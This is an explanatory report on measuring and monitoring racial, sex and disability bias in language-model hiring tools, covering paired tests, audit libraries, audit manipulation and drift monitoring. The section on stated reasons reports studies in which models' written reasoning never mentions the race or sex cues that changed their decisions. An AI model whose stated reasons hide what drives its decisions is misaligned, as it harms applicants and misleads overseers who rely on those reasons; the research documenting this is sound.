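An employer doesn't need its own hiring records to judge applicants with a language model. The employer writes a prompt (instructions in ordinary language), adds the job advert and an application, and asks for a yes or no, a score, a ranking or a short summary for a recruiter. Another method uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, much as face recognition does with a photo. Software then ranks the CVs by how similar their lists are to the advert's.

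Amazon's recruiting tool learned from CVs sent to Amazon, so its developers knew where to look for the cause of its bias. When a hiring tool uses a language model, bias can come from at least four sources. The first is the model's initial training, in which it learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. The second is further training on sample answers and people's ratings of the model's answers, meant to make it follow instructions and avoid open prejudice. The third is the prompt, which the employer or its software vendor writes. The fourth is the surrounding software, which determines how much of a long CV the model receives and what score earns an interview.

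*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) separated the effects of the two training stages. The researchers gave 29 models invented candidates for 177 occupations and explicitly stated each candidate's sex, race and any disability. Models trained through both stages selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In ten models that the researchers could test before and after the second stage, that stage multiplied the advantages for women and Black candidates by about five and the penalty for disability by two and a half.

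Before the second stage, however, the models barely responded to qualifications either. That stage increased the weight they put on qualifications by 235% to 352%, so race and sex gained only somewhat more influence than experience and education, and disability gained less. The researchers suggest that disabled candidates lose out because of the training examples. In the one model family whose data are public, the safety examples included arguments for the equality of disabled people 34% less often than arguments for equality between the sexes.

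### The paired test, step by step

The paired test copies an experiment that economists have long run on employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives a clear example of how to run it on a language model.

1. Choose names that signal a group. They took distinctively Black and distinctively white names from earlier experiments with employers.
2. Put both kinds of name on the same application for the same vacancy. They used 6,006 real adverts and four invented candidates for each, which made 24,024 pairs.
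3. Run the same version more than once, because a model can give different answers to an identical request. Gao and his colleagues instead used the setting that removes deliberate randomness, which makes answers more stable but does not guarantee that they repeat.
4. Compare the two decisions within each pair.

Testing the same CV without a name can reveal effects that a comparison of two names would miss. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that some models marked a CV down for having a gendered name, whether male or female, while others marked it up.

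Only the pairs with different decisions carry information about the gap. Write b for the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the white-named applicant, c for those in which it accepts only the Black-named one, and n for all pairs. Then:

gap = (b − c)/n

McNemar's test checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c)

A result above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose a model judges 1,000 pairs as follows.

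| | Black-named applicant accepted | Black-named applicant rejected |
|---|---|---|
| White-named applicant accepted | 600 | 40 |
| White-named applicant rejected | 20 | 340 |

The gap is 20/1,000, or 2 percentage points in favour of white names, and χ² is 19²/60, or 6.0, so the name made a real difference. But the selection rates are 64% and 62%, an impact ratio of 0.97, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. Given enough pairs, the paired test can detect effects far too small to count as adverse impact. With only 100 pairs in the same proportions, χ² would be 0.17.

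### The University of Washington study

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models built on Mistral-7B, an openly available language model. They collected 554 CVs and 571 job adverts from nine occupations and put names at the top of the CVs, using 20 names for each combination of race and sex. The surname was always Williams, whose bearers are about equally likely to be Black or white. For each advert, the software picked the 10% of CVs most similar to it, and the researchers tested whether the groups appeared equally often among them.

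White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had a significant advantage in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names were favored over Black men's names in every test that compared them.

These percentages count tests, so they don't measure how large the gaps were. They also depend on how common the names are. To mimic the US population, Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text as the Black men's names. When they used white names that were equally rare, the result reversed, with Black names having the advantage in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The models may have been responding to rarity as much as to race. Black applicants with rare names would be worse off either way, but an auditor would need to know the cause to fix the problem.

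Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, later used the same data to estimate the size of the gap. For one model, they took the top 50 CVs for each vacancy and compared the selection rates of Black and white men. The impact ratio, which they always calculated by dividing the lower rate by the higher one, averaged 0.763 and was below 0.8 in 55% of screenings. But chance differences in favour of either group also lower this ratio. If a coin toss gave each of the 50 places to a Black or a white man, the ratio would fall below 0.8 about 48% of the time. The 55% figure by itself is therefore poor evidence of racial bias.

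*Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) had chatbots write more than two million emails telling applicants whether they had got the job, and found that the chatbots tended to favour white applicants.

### Newer models and the reversal

Gao and his colleagues tested 14 chatbot models from eight suppliers, released between May 2023 and April 2026. The table shows some of the results in percentage points. A positive number means the model favoured white or male names, and a negative one means it favoured Black or female names.

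| Model | Race gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | no clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, was the only one that significantly favoured white or male names. Its race gap was slightly larger than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found within US employers. Every later model either favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, or showed no clear gap. The design was the same for every model, so the differences must come from the models. But only one model dates from 2023, so the evidence for a change between generations is weak.

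Other researchers have found bias in the same direction. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes Rozado's test of 22 models across 70 professions, in which nearly all the models favored women. Wang and his colleagues compared their results with those of past experiments on human employers, who gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants.

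Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that models that treated Black and white applicants almost equally with a plain prompt could favour one group when the prompt was more realistic. They added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap in interview rates for Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Interview rates also shifted in favour of women over men, usually by less.

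The gap persisted after the researchers removed the language about diversity from Meta's description, which had seemed the likely cause. It disappeared when they asked the models to reason in writing before deciding, then returned when they added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer who tested the models only with a plain prompt could hardly have predicted these results.

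### Why the studies disagree

Gao and his colleagues suggest that early models reproduced a preference for white names from their training text, and that later training first overcorrected this preference and then brought it close to neutral. Wang's results fit only the overcorrection part of this explanation. Models trained only to predict text already leaned slightly towards Black and female candidates, and GPT-3.5-turbo had also been through the second stage of training. The embedding models from the Washington study are a different kind of system, trained to match texts rather than to produce answers that people rate highly.

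The bias a test finds can also depend on what the model is asked. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by about 1% to 3%. A model could favour women for interviews and men for pay, so a test of only one of these outputs would miss the bias in the other.

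Some reported gaps may be due to chance or to the design of the test. Vohra and Ravikiran announced their comparisons in advance, then tested models on hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the name. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that none of Vohra and Ravikiran's 36 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The choice between asking for ratings and asking for rankings affected the results about as much as race and sex did.

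Recent models will probably show a racial gap of about three points at most in a plain yes-or-no test, more likely in favour of Black applicants than against them. Gaps by sex more often favour women and can be larger. Realistic prompts can produce much bigger gaps. Salary estimates may favour men, and disabled candidates tend to fare worse. Suppliers have released newer models since Gao's team ran its tests. A gap that favours Black or female applicants is still a problem for the employer, because US law also protects white people and men from discrimination.

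### Stated reasons and instructions against bias

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not reveal bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of several models in conditions where they had measured a gap, and found no mention of race or sex. They also looked at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name or other signals of group membership changed. Its reasoning never mentioned race or sex in these cases either.

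*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for hidden biases, which affect a model's decisions but rarely appear in its written reasons. One language model suggests features of an application that might sway a decision. Software then strengthens or removes each feature and uses McNemar's test to compare the resulting decisions. Another model checks whether the written reasons cite the feature. A bias counts as hidden if the reasons cite the feature in no more than 30% of the changed decisions.

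In the hiring test, five of the seven models had a hidden preference for women and five had one for Black-associated names, with effects of about 3 to 5 points. One model, QwQ-32B, also favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points, which a test of names alone would not have covered. In other cases, the models' reasons did cite the feature, so the researchers left it off their list of hidden preferences. Reasons that mention sex are therefore worth investigating, but a model can also favour one sex without mentioning it.

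Instructions against discrimination are also unreliable. All of Karvonen and Marks's prompts included one of four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. The instructions kept the gaps near zero with plain prompts, as earlier studies had found, but the gaps were still large when the prompts included company details.

Taking names off CVs doesn't solve the problem either. When Karvonen and Marks added a college alumni group to nameless CVs, models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The colleges may differ in other ways that matter to an employer, but a correction aimed specifically at race removed most of the gap.

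That correction works inside the model. As a model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and the difference between the averages gave them a direction associated with race. If texts about one group average 3 along this direction and texts about the other average 1, the correction sets every text to the midpoint, 2. In symbols, with v for the list, u for the direction (scaled to length 1) and m for the midpoint:

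v′ = v − (v · u − m)u

With the same treatment for sex, the gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5, but scores on a test of general knowledge dropped by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The method requires access to the model's internal numbers. An employer can apply it to a model it runs itself, but only the supplier could apply it to most commercial models.

### When the model writes the summary

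A name can also change individual results without giving any group an advantage. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) gave four models invented CVs, each under eight names, and had them write nearly a million summaries. Every summary had three factual sentences and one that assessed the applicant's fit for the job. The facts stayed largely the same, but the assessments sometimes changed. For a chief executive's post, one summary described "the ability to direct staff", while a summary of the same CV under another name mentioned only "staff management".

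Two of the four models then scored the applicants from 1 to 10. Average scores differed by race when the models scored the CVs directly. These differences nearly disappeared when the models saw only the assessment sentence, but scores for the same CV varied more between names. The share of CVs whose scores differed by at least 2 points between names rose from 5% to 14% with one scoring model and from 8% to 21% with the other. A comparison of group averages would have missed this. When the models saw the full summary, the shares were about the same as for the CVs, so the risk is greatest when someone reads only the assessment sentence.

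Much of this instability had little to do with names. Between 72% and 88% of the unusually large changes in wording after a name swap occurred in cases where the wording also changed unusually when the model ran again with the same name. An employer could therefore run each application twice and have a person review those whose wording changes, which would catch most of the fragile cases without requiring the employer to know anyone's race.

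### Auditing one decision at a time

A rejected applicant can't learn much about their own case from average gaps between groups. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, August 2026) proposes a method for checking each decision. The auditor sorts the features a system uses into qualifications and protected features, such as sex, race and being over 40. The audit replaces all the protected features with those of the favoured group, scores the person again and flags the case if the decision changes. It then estimates how many points each protected feature added or removed.

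Barach's main test used census records and a simple statistical model whose inputs included sex and race. An income above $50,000 stood in for selection. Barach did not test a language model or a real hiring system. The audit flagged 8% of decisions, and 0.9% of all decisions were rejections that would have become acceptances. Reviewing the 5% of cases with the largest change in score found 55% of those rejections, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group.

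That comparison is of limited use because the audit already identifies which rejections would change, so reviewers could read only those 0.9% and miss none. More importantly, the test defines a harmed applicant by the same two scores that the method uses to identify one, so it includes no independent evidence of discrimination to check the method against.

The method also leaves much unexplained. Reversing every flagged decision raised the impact ratio for women from 0.078 to 0.449. The ratio stayed far below 0.8 because education and working hours also differ between the sexes. In Barach's example, an applicant scored 28.1 but would have scored 66.3 with the favoured group's features. The separate figures for sex, age and race explain only about 21.5 points of this 38-point difference, because they come from a simpler model that approximates the one that produced the scores.

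Applying this to a language model would be harder, because a CV has no column for sex that an auditor can switch. The name, pronouns, clubs and choice of words can all hint at the applicant's sex, so the auditor has to rewrite the text. Keita and her colleagues show one way to separate these clues. The male and female CVs in their salary test differed in wording as well as names, with adjectives such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. They took 300 of the CVs and tried each name line with each style of wording. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the salary gap, and the wording accounted for the rest. An auditor of a single decision would also have to run both versions several times, since one changed answer may be due to chance.

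### What a paired test leaves out

Keita and her colleagues note that names suggest education, income and citizenship as well as race and sex. Names can also suggest age, as do Huey and Wilbert, two of the white men's names in the Washington study. If a model marks down one distinctively Black name, the auditor can't tell whether it responded to race, class or age. Using many names for each group helps, but only if the groups' names are similar in those other respects.

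A paired test that changes only the applicant's name compares applicants with identical qualifications, whereas real groups of applicants differ in theirs. The pymetrics models never received a name, so this test would not have revealed the adverse impact that Bommasani and colleagues found among real applicants. A language model that rewards unbroken careers could likewise disadvantage women even if it ignores names. An employer therefore needs to compare its own selection rates across groups as well as run a paired test.

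Even a good result may not last, because the supplier can change the model. In Gao's tests of OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names by 2.12 points, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap. An employer that buys recruiting software may not know which model it contains or when the vendor replaces it, and New York's yearly audit could leave a new model untested for months. The vendor can also rewrite the prompt without changing the model, and Karvonen and Marks showed that a company description is enough to create a gap. An audit result therefore applies only to the model version, prompt and settings tested. The employer should record all three and repeat the test when any of them changes. Gao's race test needed about 48,000 one-word answers per model, which a supplier could easily collect before each release.

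## What audit tools exist and what auditors still lack

A paired test of a language model takes little more than a list of names and the money to run the queries. Auditors of other systems usually need records of real decisions that include each person's group and what happened afterwards. Developers have written hundreds of tools for auditors, but few of these tools help an outsider get those records.

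### A survey of 390 tools

*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) catalogs 390 audit tools and draws on interviews with 35 people who audit AI systems or build audit tools. It includes anything an auditor might use, from software libraries to checklists, and sorts the tools into seven stages of an audit. The counts in the paper's text differ slightly from those in its summary table.

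| Stage | Example | Count in text | Count in table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering harms | A public database of AI incidents | 43 | 45 |
| Setting standards | Microsoft's fairness checklist | 184 | 194 |
| Access to models and data | NIST's face recognition tests | 12 | 13 |
| Collecting data independently | Selenium, which controls a web browser automatically | 42 | 43 |
| Analysing performance | AI Fairness 360 | 116 | 126 |
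| Communicating results | Google's Facets, which draws charts of a dataset | 2 | 2 |
| Advocacy | A hub for people fighting automated cuts to benefits | 13 | 14 |

Both sets of counts add up to more than 390, so some tools must belong to more than one stage.

Only a minority of the tools in the two largest categories are software for measuring bias. Of the 184 tools for standards, 75 are statements of principle and 41 are checklists or similar self-assessments. Only 8% of the category includes any code or data. Of the 116 tools for analysing performance, 27 measure fairness, and most of the others measure accuracy or try to explain a model's outputs.

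Counts like these are weak evidence of what auditors need. An auditor can write up results in a word processor, so having only two communication tools may not matter much, and 75 statements of principle may be no more useful than five. The interviews are better evidence. One government auditor said 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant, and the researchers found no audit tool for that job. A journalist described building a new scraper (a program that copies data from web pages) for almost every investigation, then struggling to keep it working. The interviewees all came from the researchers' own contacts in North America and Europe, so auditors elsewhere may have different problems.

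The collection ended in September 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, and much has changed since. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) found that 10 of 62 open-source fairness tools supported language models or other software that processes text. The EU's AI Act requires providers to register high-risk systems in a database, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025). This should make it easier for outsiders to learn which systems exist in Europe. The publication of audits has improved less. Ojewale's team found no registry of audit reports, and more than a year later Gerchick and colleagues still had to search for New York's hiring audits one website at a time.

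### What AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn do

Two of the best-known fairness tools, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, are free libraries for the programming language Python. Both measure bias in a table of decisions and offer methods to reduce it. IBM researchers created AI Fairness 360 to bring methods from fairness research into industry (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, *AI Fairness 360*, 2018). Microsoft researchers started Fairlearn, which is now a community project.

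The invented employer whose model flagged applicants likely to leave within a year has a table of 2,000 rows, one for each person. The columns record the person's group, whether the model flagged them and whether they left. The user tells AI Fairness 360 that group A is the disadvantaged group and that not being flagged is the favourable outcome. The library can then return these figures.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Comparison |
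|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged, among everyone | 50% | 80% | Ratio 0.625 |
| Not flagged, among those who stayed | 70% | 92.5% | Difference −0.225 |
| Not flagged, among those who left | 30% | 30% | Difference 0 |

The library also includes a combined measure, "average odds difference", which is the mean of the last two differences (about −0.11 for this model). A model with two large gaps in opposite directions could score zero.

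Fairlearn takes the same three columns and returns a table with a row for each group, along with the largest gap or smallest ratio between groups. The user still has to decide which outcome to code as 1. The model flagged 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so the ratio of selection rates is 0.625 if the employer codes "not flagged" as 1, and 0.4 if it codes "flagged" as 1. Both ratios describe the same decisions, but only the first is the impact ratio used in US employment practice.

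Users do make mistakes of this kind. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) reproduces code from a project that uses AI Fairness 360 to calculate the ratio of two groups' selection rates, then measures how far that ratio is from 0.5. The code should measure the distance from 1, which is the ratio when both groups are selected at the same rate. As written, it gives a perfect score of 0 to a model that selects one group half as often as the other, and a score of 0.5 to a model that selects both equally.

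Both libraries can also try to reduce bias before, during or after training. Before training, AI Fairness 360 can reweight the records, as Amsterdam did. During training, it can add a penalty for predictions that depend on group membership. The user sets the strength of the penalty. One credit-scoring project that Das and colleagues describe tried eight strengths between 1 and 150. A higher penalty usually makes the model somewhat less accurate, and the library cannot determine how much accuracy a lender should give up. After training, the library can reverse decisions close to the threshold in favour of the disadvantaged group. This needs no access to the model's training, but it requires knowing each person's group when making the decision, so a US employer would face the same legal objection as with a separate threshold for each race.

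AI Fairness 360 offers more than 70 measures of bias, and the user has to choose among them. IBM, which developed the library, advises using it only for allocating resources or assessing risk, and only where the protected groups are well defined. Even then, the software doesn't check whether the outcome the user supplies is a good measure of what the user wants to predict, so it could not have shown the hospital in the Obermeyer study that health care costs were a poor measure of patients' needs.

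### Who manages to use them

In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues watched 11 practitioners try both libraries. All had met fairness problems at work, but none had used such a toolkit. They first built a model from the records of about 650 Portuguese school students to decide who should get tutoring. They then spent half an hour exploring the libraries while thinking aloud, and chose one to apply to their model. They wanted more help with relating the measures to the tutoring decision and with explaining results to colleagues without technical training. Some misused the tools, which the researchers attribute largely to the little time that employers allow for fairness work. Half an hour is a short trial, but the participants' accounts of their workplaces suggest that many users would not get much longer.

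In *From Literature to Practice*, Nguyen, de Lima and colleagues (2024) gave themselves two hours to install and use each of 41 fairness testing tools, and succeeded with five. AI Fairness 360 was not among them, but one of the five needs it to run, so installation was probably not its main obstacle. A company with a legal duty to test for bias would also spend more than two hours on it. The researchers rated scikit-fairness the best of the five, and it was the only one with regular updates. Its developers have since renamed it Fairlearn, according to Das and colleagues.

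Many of the alternatives are not maintained. Mim and colleagues classed only 32% of the 62 tools in their study as active, meaning that their code had changed in the past year. A library can work for more than a year without changes, but it tends to break as the software it depends on changes.

Auditors appear to use published fairness tools more than other software professionals do. Ojewale and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 152 auditors in which 62% used existing tools such as AI Fairness 360, but only 7% followed a standard framework for the whole audit. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) reports that software professionals in general mostly improvise their tests and rarely use the published tools. Das and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 204 projects that used one of 13 fairness libraries. About 71% were for learning or experiments,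 and only 60 addressed a practical problem such as credit approval. These figures understate practical use, because companies keep most of their code private and the researchers excluded practical projects with a single contributor.

Some newer tools require no programming. *Bita* (Johnson, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos, 2025) presents a chatbot that reads a description of a system or a test plan and suggests what the testers have missed. For a sign language translator, it flagged that the plan included no older signers. This could help a team that doesn't know where to start, but the chatbot does not measure bias. Its developers tried it on simulated scenarios and did not test whether it helps people find more bias.

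### What NIST heard about monitoring

The most recent broad account of monitoring after launch is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a March report from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal staff, one for outside experts and a larger one for members of NIST's AI Consortium. The report sorts participants' remarks and excerpts from 87 papers into types of monitoring and obstacles to it. This method can show what practitioners worry about, but not how many organisations have each problem.

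Participants said there were no agreed standards for monitoring, and they were often unsure what to measure or what to do when a measurement looked wrong. They also had trouble getting enough information about the systems. A company that develops a model may not know how its customers use it, and a customer may not know what a vendor's software does with its data. Employees sometimes use AI services through personal accounts, which their employer cannot monitor.

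Cost was another obstacle. Monitoring takes computing power, human reviewers and staff who understand AI, and participants found such staff hard to hire. Suppliers have little reason to pay for monitoring if their customers don't ask for it. Participants also complained about procedure. One described months-long waits for permission to begin a study of how people use a system.

The report covers monitoring in general, with a focus on generative AI. It divides monitoring into six types: whether a system works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects on society. Fairness is not one of them. The closest question from participants was how to tell whether harmful incidents fall disproportionately on some groups, which the report lists under large-scale effects. An organisation could therefore monitor all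 six without comparing results by race or sex. Another participant asked how monitoring differs from an audit.

### Why good tools are scarce

Clearer instructions would solve some problems with audit tools, but not more basic ones such as missing demographic data. AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn both need a record of each person's demographic group, which many organisations don't have. About 60% of pymetrics's applicants had no race on record. Meta estimates race from names and addresses instead, with frequent errors.

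Privacy law, such as the European limits on using data about ethnic origin, makes the gap harder to fill. Even an organisation that holds the data may be unable to share them with an auditor. Rao and colleagues cite research on company activity logs, which may contain personal data that cannot legally be shared without consent. Removing names may not be enough, because the time and details of someone's activity can still identify them. Lighthouse avoided the data-sharing problem in Amsterdam by having the city's staff run its tests.

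Auditors often lack outcome data too, as with rejected job applicants and welfare claims that nobody investigates. One paper that Rao and colleagues reviewed describes true outcomes after launch as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Without them, a tool can compute little more than selection rates.

The right measure also depends on the use, so a hospital and an employer need different ones. One participant in NIST's workshops said their organisation could not build simple monitoring for all its systems because its metrics were calculated differently for each use. A developer can write a general tool and leave the hard choices to the user, or write a specialised one for a much smaller market. Most write general tools. In Mim's collection, 82% of the tools that analyse data or models were not designed for any particular field.

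Companies control much of what outside auditors can examine. For-profit companies built 75% of the tools in Ojewale's survey that give access to models and data, but only 19% of those for collecting data independently. A company can close its access or change the price at any time, and interviewees complained that Reddit and Twitter had begun charging for theirs. Collecting data without permission is also risky. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with Ad Observer, a tool through which users donated data. Facebook suggested that a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission required this, but backed away from that claim when the commission called it inaccurate. Auditors also worry that breaking a website's terms of use could expose them to prosecution under US anti-hacking law.

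A journalist whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed called inside access a potential trap, because the company decides what an auditor sees. The journalist preferred to study a system's outputs, since those are what affect people. Whether outside access is enough depends on where the evidence of bias lies. Studying outputs worked for the Facebook adverts but would have missed the bias in the hospital score.

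Finally, many organisations have little reason to look for bias. Finding it creates evidence for people who might sue, and fixing it can make a model less accurate or delay a launch. Nine AI practitioners interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025) described pressure to work fast and weak enforcement of ethical standards. Nine interviews can't establish how common this is, but their accounts fit what Deng's participants described. Better software makes bias easier to find, but it doesn't remove the legal and commercial risks of finding it.

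### Have commercial tools filled the gap?

The free libraries may not represent the tools a large company can buy. Rao and colleagues describe a fast-growing market for monitoring tools, both commercial and open source. Ojewale's survey included only publicly advertised or listed tools, and it ended before much of this growth. Commercial suppliers also have good reason to fix faults such as poor instructions and a lack of updates, which Nguyen and colleagues found in research tools.

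Buyers have trouble telling which products work. At NIST's workshops, participants asked what commercial monitoring tools existed and whether anyone had assessed them. Outsiders often can't inspect the tools' methods. In Ojewale's survey, about 30% of the tools for analysing performance were proprietary, compared with 22% of all the tools surveyed. Several interviewees wanted open methods because they doubted that the existing ones were valid.

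A commercial product also serves the owner who buys it and gives applicants, journalists and regulators no access. It can recalculate impact ratios every night and send an alert when one falls, which improves on a yearly audit, but it needs the same group and outcome columns as a free library and doesn't supply them when they are missing. Built-in checks don't guarantee a fair result either, as the pymetrics case showed. Commercial products may have made the calculations much easier, but neither Ojewale's team nor NIST measured how well the products detect bias.

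### How an owner can get a flattering audit

An audit can mislead even if the auditor is honest and the tools are correct. Suppose a model selects 600 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.5. The auditor asks for 250 records of each sex, and the company chooses which ones to send. It sends genuine records for 150 selected and 100 rejected people of each sex. The auditor finds a selection rate of 60% for both sexes and an impact ratio of 1.0.

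The company can also pick records whose ages and qualifications resemble those of all its applicants, so the sample looks typical. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Fukuchi and colleagues, which showed that biased sampling can fool auditors when the owner publishes a dataset as proof of fairness. If the auditor had instead drawn 250 women at random, it would have expected about 75 of them to have been selected, and the chance of finding 150 would have been practically zero.

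A black-box test avoids this trick because the auditor chooses the inputs. But a company that recognises the auditor's account could answer its queries with a fairer model than the one its customers get. Ojewale's interviewees pointed out that platforms often make this easier by requiring researchers to explain their purpose before granting access.

Owners can also limit what an auditor examines or publishes. Interviewees told Ojewale and colleagues that companies had narrowed an audit's scope or blocked its release. The researchers use the term "audit washing" for audits that make unethical practices look legitimate. A company acting in good faith could also skew an audit by sending only its most complete records. These may leave out applicants who declined to state their race, and those applicants may have fared differently.

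Internal auditors can see more of the system than external auditors can, but they depend on the company for their jobs. Verma and colleagues note that the public tends not to see internal audits as independent, partly because companies rarely release the results. External auditors are more credible only if they can get evidence without the system's owner choosing it for them. Guidehouse could not do this and worked from Meta's own totals.

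### The safeguards auditors propose

Auditors can guard against a hand-picked sample most simply by drawing the sample themselves from the full set of records. They then have to check that the set is complete, for example by comparing it with payroll or court records that the model's owner doesn't control. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) cites the two-source audit, which applies the same principle to online platforms. The auditor collects one set of results through the company's official channel and another independently, then looks for contradictions. A company that showed auditors a fairer model than the one ordinary users get would risk being caught.

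Auditors can also keep their test material secret, as NIST does with its face images. This prevents developers from preparing for the test, but a company can still submit one version of its software and sell another. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* treats the design of audits that withstand advanced manipulation as an unsolved problem.

Several of Ojewale's interviewees wanted the law to guarantee access. One proposed requiring every platform to provide a standard interface that would let researchers compare what users with different profiles or locations see. Another wanted an independent public archive of data that anyone could analyse. The journalist who distrusted inside access expected platforms to undermine any interface they controlled, and thought an exemption from anti-hacking law would be more useful. The interface and the exemption would work best together, because auditors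 could check the interface's data against data they collected independently.

Auditors need a say in the scope of an audit as well as the freedom to report what they find. Wilson and colleagues' contract with pymetrics protected their right to publish but left the company's checks on live models out of the audit.

Ojewale and colleagues also recommend legal funds for auditors who face retaliation, public money to maintain tools and a shared collection of tools and guidance. One interviewee suggested giving tools expiry dates, so that auditors don't rely on outdated ones. Another argued that designing the penalties that follow an audit should be as important as designing the audit. New York's hiring law requires audits but sets no penalty for a bad result.

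## Methods for monitoring bias while a system is in use

An organisation that runs an AI system can recalculate an audit's measures every week, but it has to decide which changes are real and which are due to chance. An employer that tests a fair model for bias once, at the usual 5% significance level, has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it repeats the test every week on new applicants, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%, assuming the tests are independent.

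The same weekly test can also miss a small, persistent gap. Suppose a model judges 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B every week, and selects 50 from group A and 43 from group B. The gap in selection rates is 0.07, and the z-test used in the pymetrics study gives 0.99, below the 1.96 needed for significance. If the counts were the same every week, the test would never detect the gap, although group B would have 364 fewer selections than group A over a year. Real counts vary, so the gap would reach significance in about one week in six, but the employer could not easily tell those weeks from false alarms.

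Combining the weeks helps, since the z-score for the first four together is 1.98. But if an employer recalculates the total every week and stops as soon as it is significant, the repeated testing again makes a false alarm more likely.

### Checking one window at a time

Amazon SageMaker Clarify divides a system's decisions into windows of time and measures bias in each. Amazon's *Bias drift for models in production* gives the example of a check every two days, with an allowed range of −0.1 to 0.1 for the difference in selection rates. A window with few decisions can show a large gap by chance, so Clarify calculates a confidence interval, a range very likely to contain the true value. It raises an alert only if the whole interval lies outside the allowed range.

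For the employer's weekly figures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.21. It overlaps the allowed range, so there is no alert. If the gap stayed at 0.07, more data would not trigger one, because the employer has chosen to tolerate a gap of that size. The method can miss gaps that the employer does not tolerate. With 100 applicants in each group, the measured gap would have to reach about 24 percentage points to trigger an alert, compared with just over 14 points with 1,000 in each group.

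AWS takes an overlap to mean that the true value is probably within the allowed range. That is too generous for a small window, since an interval from −0.07 to 0.21 is also compatible with a gap of 0.2. An employer with few applicants could use a biased model for years without an alert.

AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *Clarify availability change*, though existing customers can keep using it. The company advises everyone else to calculate the bias measures themselves, since they are simple arithmetic. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* describes a method in which the team calculates selection and error rates for each group and sends an alert when a gap between groups crosses a limit the team has set. AWS supplies default limits for accuracy but not for fairness. The alert compares only the measured gap with the limit, so a team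 that wants to account for chance variation has to add confidence intervals.

### Adding up small gaps

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries evidence over from one week to the next:

S = max(0, previous S + gap − allowance)

The allowance is the size of gap the employer is willing to ignore. The running total cannot fall below zero, so a run of good weeks cannot hide later bad ones. With an allowance of 0.05, a steady gap of 0.07 adds 0.02 to the total each week, and an alarm set at 0.10 sounds in the fifth week.

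Real weekly gaps vary, so the alarm will sometimes sound earlier or later. With 100 applicants in each group, the alarm takes an average of four or five weeks to detect a true gap of 0.07, according to a standard approximation. By the same approximation, a fair model would set off a false alarm every seven or eight months. A higher alarm level would make false alarms rarer but delay the detection of real gaps. This sum detects only gaps that disadvantage group B, so the employer needs a second one for group A, which roughly doubles the number of false alarms.

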